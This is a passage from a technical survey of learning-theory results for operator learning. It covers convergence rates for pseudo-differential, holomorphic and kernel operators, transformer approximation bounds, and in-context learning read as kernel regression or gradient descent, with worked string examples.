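*Convergence Rates for Learning Pseudo-Differential Operators* (Chen and Sanz-Alonso, 2026) studies elliptic pseudo-differential operators, a class of linear operators that includes both differential operators such as −u'' and the integral operators that invert them. From n noisy examples with Gaussian random inputs, the error is at most of order n^{−1/(2+ρ)}, up to logarithmic factors. Here ρ ≥ 0 depends on the dimension of the domain, the smoothness of the inputs and noise, and the strength of the norm used to measure the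 error. In a sufficiently weak norm, ρ = 0 and the rate is n^{−1/2}, the same as for estimating a single number. With exact data, the error falls faster than any power of n.

The method writes the operator as a matrix in a wavelet basis, in which each function is concentrated at one place and one scale. With 1,024 wavelets the matrix has about a million entries, but the number that matter grows only in proportion to the number of wavelets. Estimating only those entries by regression would bias them, because the random inputs also contain the omitted wavelets, and the regression would attribute their effects to the wavelets it includes. The method therefore fits some extra entries in each column and then discards them. The main theorem covers domains without a boundary, such as a circle or a sphere, so it does not apply to the string, which has two ends.

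Linear theory covers Darcy's equation as a map from the source f to the pressure u, but not as a map from the permeability a to u. The second map is often holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex inputs and is differentiable there, like a function with a convergent power series. In one dimension, u depends on a through averages of 1/a and y/a, and 1/a has a power series around any positive value of a. Brugiapaglia and colleagues note that when the coefficient of the diffusion equation is a fixed function plus a weighted sum of other fixed functions, the solution is holomorphic in the weights.

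Two known results apply to holomorphic operators. With n noisy training samples, the error is about n^{−κ/(2κ+4)}, where κ is larger for smoother input and output functions. This rate approaches n^{−1/2} as κ grows. With n exact samples, the error can fall like n^{−(1/p−1/2)}, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. Here p is between 0 and 1, and it is small if the influence of successive input coefficients fades quickly.

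Both results concern models that reduce each function to a list of coefficients and then apply an ordinary feed-forward network, not transformers. The noisy result holds for any network in the class that minimises the training error. The exact-data result holds for specially designed networks in which only the last layer is freely trainable. For fully trainable networks, a related theorem shows that some minimisers of the training error reach the fast rate, but does not show that all of them do.

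Another easier class consists of the operators that a given architecture approximates well, for example those that a Fourier neural operator of size m can approximate with an error of order m^{−α}. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that the best possible error from n training examples for this class shrinks as n^{−β}, with β between 1/(2 + 16/α) and 1/2. The upper limit of 1/2 holds even with exact data and however large α is. Checking whether a new equation's solution operator belongs to this class is hard, because it requires knowing how well Fourier neural operators approximate that operator.

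The table gives one example of each class, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Class of operators | Data | Worst-case error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, λ_j = j^{−2} | Noisy | 1/log n (conjectured) | The square of n |
| Approximable by Fourier neural operators, α = 8 | Exact | n^{−1/4} or better | At most 16 times n |
| Holomorphic, κ = 4 | Noisy | n^{−1/3} or better | At most 8 times n |
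| Elliptic pseudo-differential, ρ = 0 | Noisy | n^{−1/2} or better | At most 4 times n |
| Holomorphic, p = 1/2 | Exact | n^{−3/2} | 1.6 times n |

### A data rate for transformers

Yan and colleagues keep the mild assumption about the operator but restrict the inputs. In many applications, a few numbers describe each input, such as the position and height of a bump-shaped load. They measure the size of a family of inputs by its covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every input in the family lies within distance r of at least one of them. For a family with d_U parameters, this number is about r^{−d_U}, and they call d_U the intrinsic dimension of the inputs.

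Their other assumptions concern smoothness. The operator is Hölder continuous with exponent γ, so changing the input by δ changes the output by at most a constant times δ^γ. The Lipschitz case is γ = 1. The input functions have smoothness α on a domain of dimension d₁, and the output functions have smoothness β on a domain of dimension d₂, where β is at most 1.

The proof explicitly constructs a transformer. It uses anchor functions u_1, u_2, … such that every input is close to at least one, and anchor points z_1, z_2, … such that every output position is close to at least one. The network stores the true output 𝒢(u_k)(z_l) for every pair. Given a new input u and a position y, it returns a weighted average of the stored values, with most of the weight on pairs where u_k is close to u and z_l is close to y.

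Softmax can produce these weights from dot products, just as it produces a Gaussian bump around a point. The score for the anchor function u_k is 2M⟨u, u_k⟩ − M‖u_k‖², where ⟨u, u_k⟩ is the integral of u·u_k and M controls how sharply the weights concentrate. The scores for the anchor points have the same form. The first transformer block computes the scores from the samples of u, and the second applies one softmax head over a list with one token for each pair (u_k, z_l). This head assigns its attention weights to stored solutions rather than to points of the domain, so the weights are unrelated to a Green's function.

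Counting the parts of this network gives the rate. For an error of ε, the anchor functions must come within about ε^{1/γ} of every input, which takes about ε^{−d_U/γ} of them. The anchor points must be about ε^{1/β} apart, which takes ε^{−d₂/β} points. Sharper weights also need more accurate integrals, and hence more input samples, and the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of samples. In total, the network needs about ε^{−s} parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where

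$$s=\frac{d_U}{\gamma}+\frac{d_2}{\beta}+\frac{2d_1(\gamma+2)}{\alpha\gamma}.$$

A network with N parameters can therefore reach an error of order N^{−1/s}. Earlier theorems about transformers established universality without a rate.

The data rate comes from a trade-off, because a larger network can approximate the operator better but has more parameters to determine from the same data. For the network in the class with the lowest training error, the expected squared error is at most of order ε² + ε^{−s}/n. Setting the two terms equal gives ε^{2+s} = 1/n, so the expected squared error is at most of order n^{−2/(2+s)}, again up to logarithmic factors.

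For example, if d_U = 2 and all the other constants are 1, then s = 2 + 1 + 2·3 = 9. Halving the error then takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many parameters, and halving the squared error takes 2^{11/2}, or about 45, times as much data. Sampling the inputs contributes 6 of the 9. For very smooth inputs that term nearly vanishes, so s falls to about 3 and halving the squared error takes about 5.7 times as much data.

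The number of output measurements per function matters much less than the number of functions. It enters the bound only through the factor 1 + σ²/n_y, where σ² measures the noise and n_y is the number of measurements. For σ² = 1, going from one measurement per function to infinitely many improves the bound no more than doubling the number of functions would.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of the intrinsic dimension on two equations. Burgers' equation describes waves that steepen and lose energy to friction, and the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation describes water waves, including solitons, which keep their shape as they travel. For each equation, they trained a transformer on 32 to 1,024 functions to map the initial wave to the wave at a later time. They then measured its mean squared error on 128 new functions and fitted a power law n^{−p} to the error, where n is the number of training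 functions.

| Equation | Intrinsic dimension | Fitted p | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 2 | 2.83 | 1.3 times |
| Burgers | 8 | 2.51 | 1.3 times |
| KdV | 4 | 2.10 | 1.4 times |
| KdV | 8 | 1.47 | 1.6 times |

As the theorem predicts, the error falls more slowly for the family with the higher dimension. This is limited evidence, because there are only two families per equation and they may differ in other ways that matter. The measured exponents don't match the theorem, since they are all well above 1 and the predicted exponent 2/(2+s) is always below 1. Between 32 and 1,024 functions, the bound for s = 9 falls by a factor of 1.9, while the fitted law for the easier Burgers family falls by a factor of about 18,000.

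The experiments are consistent with the theorem, because it gives an upper bound, which Yan and colleagues say they did not intend to describe optimal exponents. The theorem also lets the network grow with the data, while the experiments used the same architecture for every n. The constructed network differs from practical ones because its first block has more attention heads than there are tokens. The data bound assumes that training finds the lowest possible training error, which gradient descent may not do.

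### Recovering a kernel from outputs

The second target is the kernel itself. Zhang, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Minimax rate for learning kernels in operators*, study models of the form

$$f(x)=\int \phi(s)\,g[u](x,s)\,ds+\text{noise},$$

where g is known and the kernel φ is not. If g[u](x,s) = u(x − s), the operator is a convolution. If g[u](x,s) = u(x+s) + u(x−s) − 2u(x), it is the right-hand side of the nonlocal diffusion equation, with φ as the jump rate. The data are n pairs (u, f).

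Recovering the kernel φ of a convolution (deconvolution) is difficult because it requires dividing by the Fourier coefficients of the input u. The convolution multiplies each coefficient of φ by the corresponding coefficient of u, and smooth inputs have tiny coefficients at high frequencies. If the coefficient of u at some frequency is 0.01, noise of 0.001 in the output's coefficient becomes an error of 0.1 in the coefficient of φ. The problem is ill-posed, because arbitrarily small changes in the data can correspond to large changes in the recovered kernel.

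To quantify this, Zhang and colleagues split φ into components ψ_1, ψ_2, … of unit size, which are the eigenfunctions of what they call the normal operator. The eigenvalue λ_k is the average squared size of the output that ψ_k produces on its own. A component is hard to detect in the data if λ_k is small and impossible to detect if λ_k = 0.

Some components of a kernel can be invisible in the data. In one of their examples, the functions are periodic and the random inputs contain only cosines of frequency m or higher. For m = 3, adding a constant or a wave of frequency 1 or 2 to the kernel changes none of the outputs, so we cannot tell from any amount of data whether the kernel contains these components. The constant loads on the string also leave the kernel undetermined, because many different kernels fit the data exactly.

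Even if the data cover every argument of the kernel, they may not determine it. The exploration measure describes which arguments the data cover. Here its density at the offset s is proportional to the average of |g[u](x,s)|² over inputs and positions, and the error of an estimated kernel counts only where this density is positive. For instance, if all the loads on a string vanish on the right half, they contain no information about the kernel there. In the periodic example the exploration measure is uniform, so the data cover every offset equally, but parts of the kernel still have no effect on the outputs. Recovery also requires different kernels to produce different outputs. The coercivity condition quantifies this by requiring the output error to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the kernel error, which means that all the eigenvalues λ_k must stay above some positive number. Integral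 operators of the kind above violate this condition because their eigenvalues tend to zero.

Without coercivity, the rate depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decay. Suppose λ_k = k^{−τ}, and let θ_k be the coefficient of φ on the component ψ_k. Zhang and colleagues measure the smoothness of the kernel by a number β > 0 such that the sum of θ_k²/λ_k^β is finite, which automatically excludes the invisible components. An estimator that keeps the first J components makes two errors:

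- The omitted components contribute at most about λ_J^β = J^{−βτ} to the squared error.
- Noise in the component k contributes about 1/(nλ_k), because the estimator divides by a small number. Summed over J components, this is about J^{τ+1}/n.

Setting the two equal gives J^{βτ+τ+1} = n and a squared error of order

$$n^{-\frac{\beta\tau}{\beta\tau+\tau+1}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is the minimax rate. For eigenvalues that decay exponentially, the rate is n^{−β/(β+1)}, regardless of how fast they decay. To reach these rates, they modify least squares. With random data, the smallest eigenvalue in the regression can in rare cases be far below its expected value, and dividing by it would ruin the estimate, so their estimator returns zero in those cases.

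For τ = 2 and β = 1, the rate is n^{−2/5}, so halving the squared error of the kernel estimate takes 5.7 times as much data. With direct but noisy measurements of the kernel, the rate would be n^{−2/3}, and halving the squared error would take 2.8 times as much.

Predicting outputs is easier than either. An error of size e in component k adds only λ_k e² to the squared prediction error, which cancels the factor 1/λ_k from the noise. The same calculation for prediction gives n^{−4/5}, so halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data. The components that the data hardly determine also hardly affect predictions, as long as new inputs resemble the old ones. In the periodic example, a constant error in φ affects the output only when the input's average isn't zero.

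The setting of this theory differs substantially from that of transformers. The kernel φ depends only on s and is the same for every input, and the operator is linear in φ, so fitting φ is a least-squares problem with a unique solution once the invisible components are removed. An attention kernel changes with the input and depends nonlinearly on the query and key matrices.

### Recovering attention-style interactions

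Zucker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models*, study a model that is closer to attention. The input consists of T tokens x_1, …, x_T, each a vector of d numbers, and the output for token i is

$$Y_i=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\phi\!\left(x_i^{\top}A\,x_j\right)+\text{noise}.$$

The unknown matrix A corresponds to W_Qᵀ W_K/√m in the attention score, and the unknown function φ replaces the exponential. The data are n independent lists of tokens with their outputs.

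The model omits much of a transformer. It has one layer and one head, each output is a single number, and the value is the same for every token. It also has no softmax denominator. Zucker and colleagues argue that with many tokens the denominator is close to its average, and they treat it as a constant that φ can absorb. This is a substantial simplification for operator learning, because the weight between two points then depends only on their two tokens and not on the whole input function.

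The data can determine only the combined interaction g(x,y) = φ(xᵀAy), not A and φ separately. For example, if φ(t) = e^t, replacing A by 2A and φ(t) by e^{t/2} leaves every output unchanged. Fixing φ as the exponential, as softmax attention does, removes this ambiguity. However, a trained model's query and key matrices, which together determine A, are not unique even if its attention weights are, because doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix gives the same scores.

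The main theorem gives the rate for g. If φ has smoothness β, the squared error is of order

$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+1}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on the power of n. This is the rate for estimating a function of one variable from direct noisy measurements, although g is a function of 2d variables and the data contain only averages of it. The exponent does not depend on the token dimension d, the number of tokens T or the rank r of A.

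The reason is that g depends on its 2d variables only through the single number xᵀAy. Estimating φ is a one-dimensional problem, and estimating A adds a term of about rd/n, since a matrix of rank r has on the order of rd free parameters. The second term is the smaller one if

$$rd\le\left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{\frac{1}{2\beta+1}}.$$

This condition is quite restrictive. For β = 2 and a million examples, the right-hand side is about 9. For tokens with 128 components and a matrix of rank 2, rd is 256, and the condition requires about 34 trillion examples. With fewer examples, the term for A dominates, so the error depends on the dimension. That term grows only in proportion to d, so the problem is still far easier than estimating a general function of 2d variables.

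Zucker and colleagues checked the rates in simulations where they knew the true φ and A. They represented φ by smooth piecewise polynomials (splines) and alternated between fitting φ by least squares and adjusting A by gradient steps. The error fell at nearly the same rate for token dimensions of 1, 5 and 30. The fitted exponent was −0.81 for β = 2 and −0.90 for β = 7, compared with theoretical values of −0.80 and −0.93.

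Recovering g from averages is possible because this model satisfies a coercivity condition. The exploration measure here is the distribution of pairs of distinct tokens (x_i, x_j), so the theorem controls the error of g only on the kinds of pairs that occur in the data. Let Δ(x,y) be the error of an estimated interaction. The resulting squared error in the output of token 1 is the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j\ne 1}\Delta(x_1,x_j)\right)^2.$$

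Expanding the square gives T − 1 terms of the form Δ(x_1,x_j)² and many cross terms of the form Δ(x_1,x_2)Δ(x_1,x_3). Suppose that all tokens are interchangeable and that x_2 and x_3 are independent once x_1 and any common influences are fixed. Then the average of each cross term is itself the average of a square, so it cannot be negative. Dropping the cross terms leaves

$$\text{output error}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{T-1}\,\mathbb E\,\Delta(x_1,x_2)^2.$$

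A large error in the interaction must therefore cause an error in the outputs. Samples of a random function at independent random points satisfy the assumption because they are independent once the function is fixed, but samples on a fixed grid don't because the tokens are not interchangeable.

The factor 1/(T − 1) seriously limits operator learning, and it cannot be removed in general. Suppose the tokens are independent random numbers between −1/2 and 1/2 and the estimated interaction is wrong by xy, an error with a typical size of 0.083. With 1,001 tokens, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so their average over j is typically only 0.0026. The squared error in the output is therefore 1,000 times smaller than the squared error in the interaction.

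For this reason, the constant in Zucker and colleagues' upper bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens T, while the constant in their lower bound shrinks like T^{−2β/(2β+1)}. With β = 2 and 1,000 tokens, the dependence on T alone separates the bounds by a factor of about 250,000. The rate is independent of the number of tokens only in that the power of n stays the same.

Wang, Seroussi and Lu (2023), in *Optimal minimax rate of learning nonlocal interaction kernels*, found the same rate, n^{−2β/(2β+1)}, in an earlier model with a fixed number of particles that attract or repel each other with a strength that depends on their distance. They note that the problem becomes an ill-posed deconvolution as the number of particles goes to infinity, and they expect the rate then to depend on how the eigenvalues decay, as it does for Zhang and colleagues' kernels.

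When the tokens are samples of a function, adding tokens refines the grid. A finer grid makes an attention layer's outputs more accurate by bringing the layer closer to its continuum limit, but it also weakens the guarantee that those outputs determine the kernel.

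## Attention as kernel regression over example functions

In the layers described so far, a token is usually a sample or a piece of one function, and the attention weights connect places in the domain. A token can also hold a whole example, such as a load on the string together with the sag it causes. Attention then compares a new load with each example load and weights the example sags accordingly to predict the new sag. This comparison uses a reproducing kernel, whereas the Green's function is an integral kernel. Kernel regression, an old method that needs no neural network, makes predictions from the same kind of comparison.

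### Fitting an operator with a reproducing kernel

Take n example pairs (f_1, u_1), …, (f_n, u_n) and a similarity S(f, g) between input functions. Two common choices are the linear kernel, which is the integral of f·g, and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖f − g‖²/2ℓ²). Kernel ridge regression looks for the operator O that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i-O f_i\|^2+\lambda\|O\|^2.$$

The norm ‖O‖ comes from the kernel and is large for operators that vary more than the kernel allows for. The number λ sets how much fit to give up for a smaller norm. The solution has a closed form. For a new input f,

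$$\hat u=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,u_i,\qquad (\mathbf S+\lambda I)\,c=s,$$

where **S** is the matrix of similarities S(f_i, f_j) and s is the vector of similarities S(f, f_i). The prediction is a combination of the example outputs, with one coefficient per example. The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. A linear kernel produces a linear operator, while a Gaussian kernel can fit a nonlinear one.

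This version fits each output point separately, so it doesn't use the sag at 0.3 to help predict the sag at 0.31. An operator-valued kernel is more general. For each pair of inputs f and g, it returns a linear operator on output functions, such as S(f, g)T, where T is a smoothing operator.

### Comparison with neural operators

Batlle, Darcy and colleagues (2023) turned this formula into a complete method in *Kernel Methods are Competitive for Operator Learning*. They describe each input by its values at fixed points, predict the output's values at another set of points by kernel regression, and interpolate between those values with a second reproducing kernel. The same interpolation moves a function from a new grid to the training grid, and they note that it could do this for any model tied to one grid.

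The experiment on Darcy's equation used 1,000 pairs of permeability and pressure on 841 grid points. Each input was compressed to 202 numbers, which kept 95% of the variance, and the regression was fitted with standard software.

| Method | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Kernel regression, linear kernel | 6.74% |
| DeepONet | 2.91% |
| Kernel regression, rational quadratic kernel | 2.87% |
| Fourier neural operator | 2.41% |
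| DeepONet with output functions taken from the data | 2.32% |

The rational quadratic kernel resembles the Gaussian but decays more slowly. The linear kernel's large error is expected because the map from permeability to pressure is nonlinear. On this problem the better kernel only ties with the weakest network, but across the study's benchmarks kernel regression matched or beat the networks in most cases. These comparisons date from 2023 and include no transformer.

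Batlle and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error over a ball of smooth inputs goes to zero when the number of examples grows first and both sets of grid points then become dense. The target operator must have bounded derivatives of every order on the ball, and the training inputs must eventually come close to every possible vector of input values. The second condition is hard to meet with 202 numbers per input, for the same reason that general operators have slow minimax rates.

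The exact formula also becomes expensive. Factoring **S** takes about n³/3 multiplications, which is 0.3 billion for 1,000 examples and a million times more for 100,000. *Kernel Methods for Learning Operators with Multiple Inputs and Outputs* (2026) names this expensive representation as the weak point of existing kernel methods. *A Kernel-based Stochastic Approximation Framework for Nonlinear Operator Learning* avoids the matrix by processing one pair at a time. If h is the current operator and (f_t, u_t) is the next pair, the update changes the prediction for any input f by

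$$\eta\,S(f,f_t)\,\bigl(u_t-h(f_t)\bigr),$$

which is the current error on the example, multiplied by a step size η and by the similarity between f and f_t. *Resolution-Independent Analysis of Encoder–Decoder Operator Learning via Limiting Kernels* (2026) proves upper and lower error bounds for this type of training when a finite encoding replaces each function. An attention layer can perform the same kind of update for all the examples at once.

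### Using what is known about the equation

*Improving Learning of Green's Functions Through Kernel Decomposition* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces what a kernel estimator must learn from data by building in part of the Green's function, which it writes as G = Φ − H. The term Φ contains the singularity at y = x and is often known in advance. The term H is smooth inside the domain and corrects for the boundary.

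The string shows how much this can help, although their theory starts at two dimensions. Here Φ(x, y) = −|x − y|/2, so

$$H(x,y)=\Phi-G=\left(x-\tfrac12\right)\left(y-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac14.$$

G has infinite rank, but H has rank two. Chen and colleagues subtract the known part from the data and fit a linear operator to the remainder. In their bounds, the error from sampling the input converges two orders faster, so halving the sample spacing reduces it by an additional factor of four. The bounds apply to the best operator the method can represent, so they exclude the error from having finitely many training pairs.

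Hu and Ortega (2026), in *Kernel Learning of PDE Solution Operators*, assume that the linear equation is known and use no function pairs. They look for a function in the kernel's space that nearly satisfies the equation at N random points of the domain and its boundary. This function depends linearly on the source and boundary values, so one calculation gives an approximate solution operator for all such inputs. With a suitable ridge parameter, the error is at most of order N^{−γ/(2γ+2)}, where γ measures the smoothness of the inputs. For γ = 1 this is N^{−1/4}, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many points.

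On a high-frequency Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, the method was more accurate and needed less computation than one that learns a Green's function from input-output pairs. The comparison is uneven because only the first method had access to the equation. Changing the permeability in Darcy's equation gives a different linear equation, which needs a new calculation.

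### Inferring an operator from examples in the input

A standard neural operator learns one operator during training. An in-context operator network (ICON) is a transformer whose input contains several example pairs and a new input function. As *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes it, the network infers the hidden operator from the examples without changing its parameters. The training data come from many operators, such as strings with different tensions, and the network must predict the sag of a string it has never seen.

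Like a transformer learning in context, kernel regression predicts outputs from examples, but it does so with a fixed formula. This suggests that a transformer's layers might be carrying out kernel regression. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (Mishra, Patel and Tewari, 2025) proves that the layers can do this.

In their setup, token i holds a pair (f_i, u_i), and the last token holds the new input f with zero in place of its output. Queries and keys come only from the input functions. The attention score between two tokens is S(f_i, f_j) or, more generally, an operator-valued kernel, with no softmax. The values come only from the outputs, and a mask stops the last token from contributing to the others. Let r_i be the output part of token i, which starts as u_i, and let p be the prediction, which starts at zero. With the right parameters, one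 layer performs

$$r_i\leftarrow r_i-\delta\sum_{j=1}^{n}S(f_i,f_j)\,r_j,\qquad p\leftarrow p+\delta\sum_{j=1}^{n}S(f,f_j)\,r_j .$$

(The last token actually stores −p, because the same subtraction applies to every token.)

This is gradient descent on the sum of squared errors over the examples, starting from the zero operator. In the kernel's space, the direction of steepest descent at O is the sum of S(f_i, ·)(u_i − O f_i) over the examples. The example tokens store the residuals u_i − O f_i, so each layer just weights them by similarity and adds them. After ℓ layers, p equals O_ℓ f, where O_ℓ is the operator after ℓ gradient steps.

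### Two example pairs

Suppose the example loads on the string are f_1 = 1 and f_2 = x, with sags u_1 = x(1 − x)/2 and u_2 = (x − x³)/6. The new load f = 1 − x equals f_1 − f_2, so its true sag is u_1 − u_2, which is 0.0625 at the middle of the string.

With the linear kernel, the similarities between the new load and the examples are

$$S(f,f_1)=\int_0^1(1-x)\,dx=\tfrac12,\qquad S(f,f_2)=\int_0^1(1-x)\,x\,dx=\tfrac16 .$$

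For δ = 1, the first layer therefore predicts u_1/2 + u_2/6. At the middle, u_1 is 0.125 and u_2 is 0.0625, so the prediction there is 0.0729.

The same layer also updates the examples. Their similarities are S(f_1, f_1) = 1, S(f_1, f_2) = 1/2 and S(f_2, f_2) = 1/3, so the residuals become r_1 = −u_2/2 and r_2 = 2u_2/3 − u_1/2. The second layer adds r_1/2 + r_2/6 to the prediction, and later layers continue in the same way.

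| Layers | Coefficient of u_1 | Coefficient of u_2 | Sag at the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.028 | 0.0538 |
| 10 | 0.676 | −0.395 | 0.0598 |
| 50 | 0.979 | −0.960 | 0.0623 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0.0625 |

Convergence is slow because the two example loads are similar. The matrix **S** has eigenvalues 1.27 and 0.066, and each layer reduces the error along the second eigenvector by only 6.6%.

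A softmax over the same similarities would give weights of 0.58 and 0.42 and a sag of 0.099 at the middle. Any single softmax average of the example sags lies between 0.0625 and 0.125 there, and it reaches the correct value only by copying u_2, which has the wrong shape elsewhere.

The regression also implies an estimate of the Green's function. In the limit, the prediction is an integral of the load against the kernel

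$$\hat G(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}u_i(x)\,(\mathbf S^{-1})_{ij}\,f_j(y).$$

At x = 1/2 this equals 1/8 for every y, whereas the true G(1/2, y) is a triangle with a peak of 1/4. The predictions are exact for every load of the form a + bx, but for a unit weight at the middle, the predicted sag at that point is half the true value. For a linear kernel, the rank of the implied integral kernel is at most the number of examples.

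### When the prediction is optimal

Mishra and colleagues prove that the deep limit is the best possible predictor under a strong assumption about the data. Given the input functions, the example outputs and the unknown output must be jointly Gaussian, with a covariance equal to the kernel that the attention layer uses. The average of the unknown output given the examples is then the regression formula with λ = 0, and this average has the smallest expected squared error. Repeated layers reach it because the inverse of a matrix is the sum of a series,

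$$\mathbf S^{-1}=\delta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\delta\,\mathbf S)^k ,$$

if the norm of I − δ**S** is below one. Each layer adds one more term.

For operator-valued kernels, **S** becomes an operator on lists of functions, and the norm condition can fail. Mishra and colleagues' experiments use kernels of the form S(f, g)T, where T is a smoothing operator. The eigenvalues of T tend to zero, so in the continuum the norm equals one and some components of the residuals shrink arbitrarily slowly. The condition can hold on a finite grid, but a finer grid may require more layers. The smoothing does not change the limit, because T and its inverse cancel when the data are exact.

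In the first experiment, Mishra and colleagues generated random operators on a two-dimensional periodic domain from four choices of S and set the transformer's parameters to the values in the theorem. Averaged over 50 random operators, the error fell from layer to layer when the attention kernel matched the one used to generate the data, and the matched kernel had the lowest error in the deep limit. These results confirm the algebra but do not show what parameters training would find.

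A second theorem addresses training. If the input distribution has a rotational symmetry and the kernel has a matching invariance, there are parameters of the gradient-descent type at which the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Mishra and colleagues interpret these parameters as minimisers, but the theorem only shows that they are near-stationary points, which could also be saddle points.

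They then trained networks of 250 layers and compared the learned query and key operators across layers. The average cosine similarity between them approached one, as the theorem predicts, even for three kernels that violate its invariance assumption. They could not compute the operator that the theorem predicts, so the comparison is indirect. They also fixed the form of the value operators throughout training, so the network could not have learned a different kind of update.

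### Training one linear layer

Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, analyse a much smaller model, but they prove what happens when it is trained on finite data. Each task is a matrix A, and the prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) with A y_i = x_i. For a new x the model has to predict y = A⁻¹x. It is a single attention layer without softmax:

$$\hat y=P\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^{\top}\right)Q\,x .$$

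The score of example i is x_iᵀQx and its value is P y_i, so for P = I the layer takes one gradient step with a linear kernel, except that Q first transforms the new input x. Since y_i = A⁻¹x_i, the prediction equals P A⁻¹ Σ_n Q x, where Σ_n is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the prompt. With many examples Σ_n approaches the input covariance Σ, so with P = I and Q = Σ⁻¹ the prediction approaches A⁻¹x for every A. This layer learns one inverse during training and applies it to every prompt, whereas the deep network of Mishra and colleagues inverts a similarity matrix for each prompt.

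Let N be the number of training tasks, n the number of examples per task in training and m the number at test time, with m ≤ n. Cole and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected squared error is at most of order

$$\frac1m+\frac1{n^2}+\frac1{\sqrt N}.$$

The 1/m term comes from the difference between Σ and Σ_m, the same average over the m test examples. The 1/n² term arises because training on prompts of length n makes the best Q differ from Σ⁻¹ by about 1/n. The last term improves to 1/N under a condition on the distribution of tasks that could not be verified but that the paper's experiments support.

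The 1/m error term is large, given that the data are exact. In one dimension, the prediction is the true answer times the ratio of the average of x_i² to its expected value. For Gaussian inputs, the prediction's typical relative error is √(2/m), which is 14% for 100 examples and 1.4% for 10,000. A single exact pair would determine A, because A = x_1/y_1.

To apply this to differential equations, Cole and colleagues represent functions by d coefficients. Their equation is −(a u′)′ + V u = f on the unit interval, with u zero at both ends. Each choice of the functions a and V is one task, and the model has to map f to u. They measure the error in the H¹ norm, which includes the error in the slope. The bound on its square is of order

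$$\frac1{d^2}+\frac{d^2}{m}+\frac{\alpha_1}{n^2}+\frac{\alpha_2}{\sqrt N},$$

where α_1 and α_2 depend on d and on the distribution of f. More coefficients represent the solution better but make the estimation harder. Balancing the first two terms gives d = m^{1/4} and a squared error of order m^{−1/2}. With 10,000 examples in the prompt, that means only 10 coefficients.

In experiments with d = 32 sine functions and up to 20,000 tasks, the H¹ error fell like 1/m and 1/n², as the theory predicts, and faster than 1/√N in the number of tasks. Because d was fixed, these experiments do not test the trade-off between d and m. Cole and colleagues subtracted the error that remains with very large samples, so the curves show how fast the error falls, not its total size.

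### New operators and new inputs

The model handles new operators well if the training operators are varied enough. Cole and colleagues call the training tasks diverse relative to the test tasks if every parameter setting that is optimal for training, with unlimited data, is also optimal for testing. The extra error from the new operators then shrinks like 1/m. In the experiments, the error still fell as the prompt grew when the distributions of a and V changed.

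Variety here means more than a large number of tasks. Suppose that all training matrices are diagonal in the same basis. Then P = K and Q = Σ⁻¹K⁻¹ fit every one of them perfectly for any invertible K that is diagonal in that basis, because K A⁻¹K⁻¹ = A⁻¹. For K with diagonal entries 1 and 2, however, a test matrix A⁻¹ with ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere becomes

$$K A^{-1}K^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.25\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

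Uniform strings on uniform elastic supports, where a and V are constants, have this defect. The sine functions diagonalise all of their equations, so no number of such strings would determine P and Q. Cole and colleagues saw the corresponding failure when they trained only on multiples of the identity matrix. A model that started near P = Q = I generalised to other matrices, while one that started near another optimal pair did worse.

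If the inputs change instead of the operators, the model fails however long the prompt is, because Q contains the inverse covariance of the training inputs. In one dimension, doubling the variance of the inputs at test time doubles every prediction. The experiments show the same failure when the distribution of f changes. Kernel regression with λ = 0 would not have this problem, because it inverts the similarity matrix of the examples it is given.

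### From these proofs to ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers differ from both models. They apply softmax, and training can give them any parameters. Their query and key matrices also differ, so their scores need not be symmetric. Removing the softmax matters because a gradient step needs unnormalised similarities. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also proves its one-step result for classification with a kernel in place of the softmax.

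*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) closes part of this gap for ordinary regression, where the inputs are vectors and the outputs are numbers. If the attention scores are −‖x_i − x_j‖²/2v², for a width v, softmax returns the Gaussian kernel matrix with each row divided by its sum. This matrix still gives a convergent iteration for the ridge system with each row rescaled. Feed-forward layers do the remaining arithmetic, and an extra token at x = 0 lets them recover the row sums. To reach a prediction error ε, the construction needs a depth proportional to log(1/ε) if λ grows in proportion to the number of examples. If λ is fixed, the sufficient depth grows with the number of examples.

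They also trained standard 12-layer transformers, with no built-in solver, on random functions drawn with a Gaussian kernel. From layer to layer, the predictions approached those of exact kernel ridge regression, and longer prompts needed more layers. When they compared the networks with regression based on a different kernel, the agreement first rose and then declined in later layers. The networks had therefore learned the kernel of their training data, which Mishra and colleagues had to specify by hand.

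This is the best evidence that ordinary training leads to kernel regression, but it tells us more about the networks' answers than about the algorithm that produces them. Yan, Li and colleagues compared the layers with five iterative solvers, and the late layers matched all five about equally well because all five converge to the same solution. They acknowledge that the experiments do not show which algorithm the networks use.

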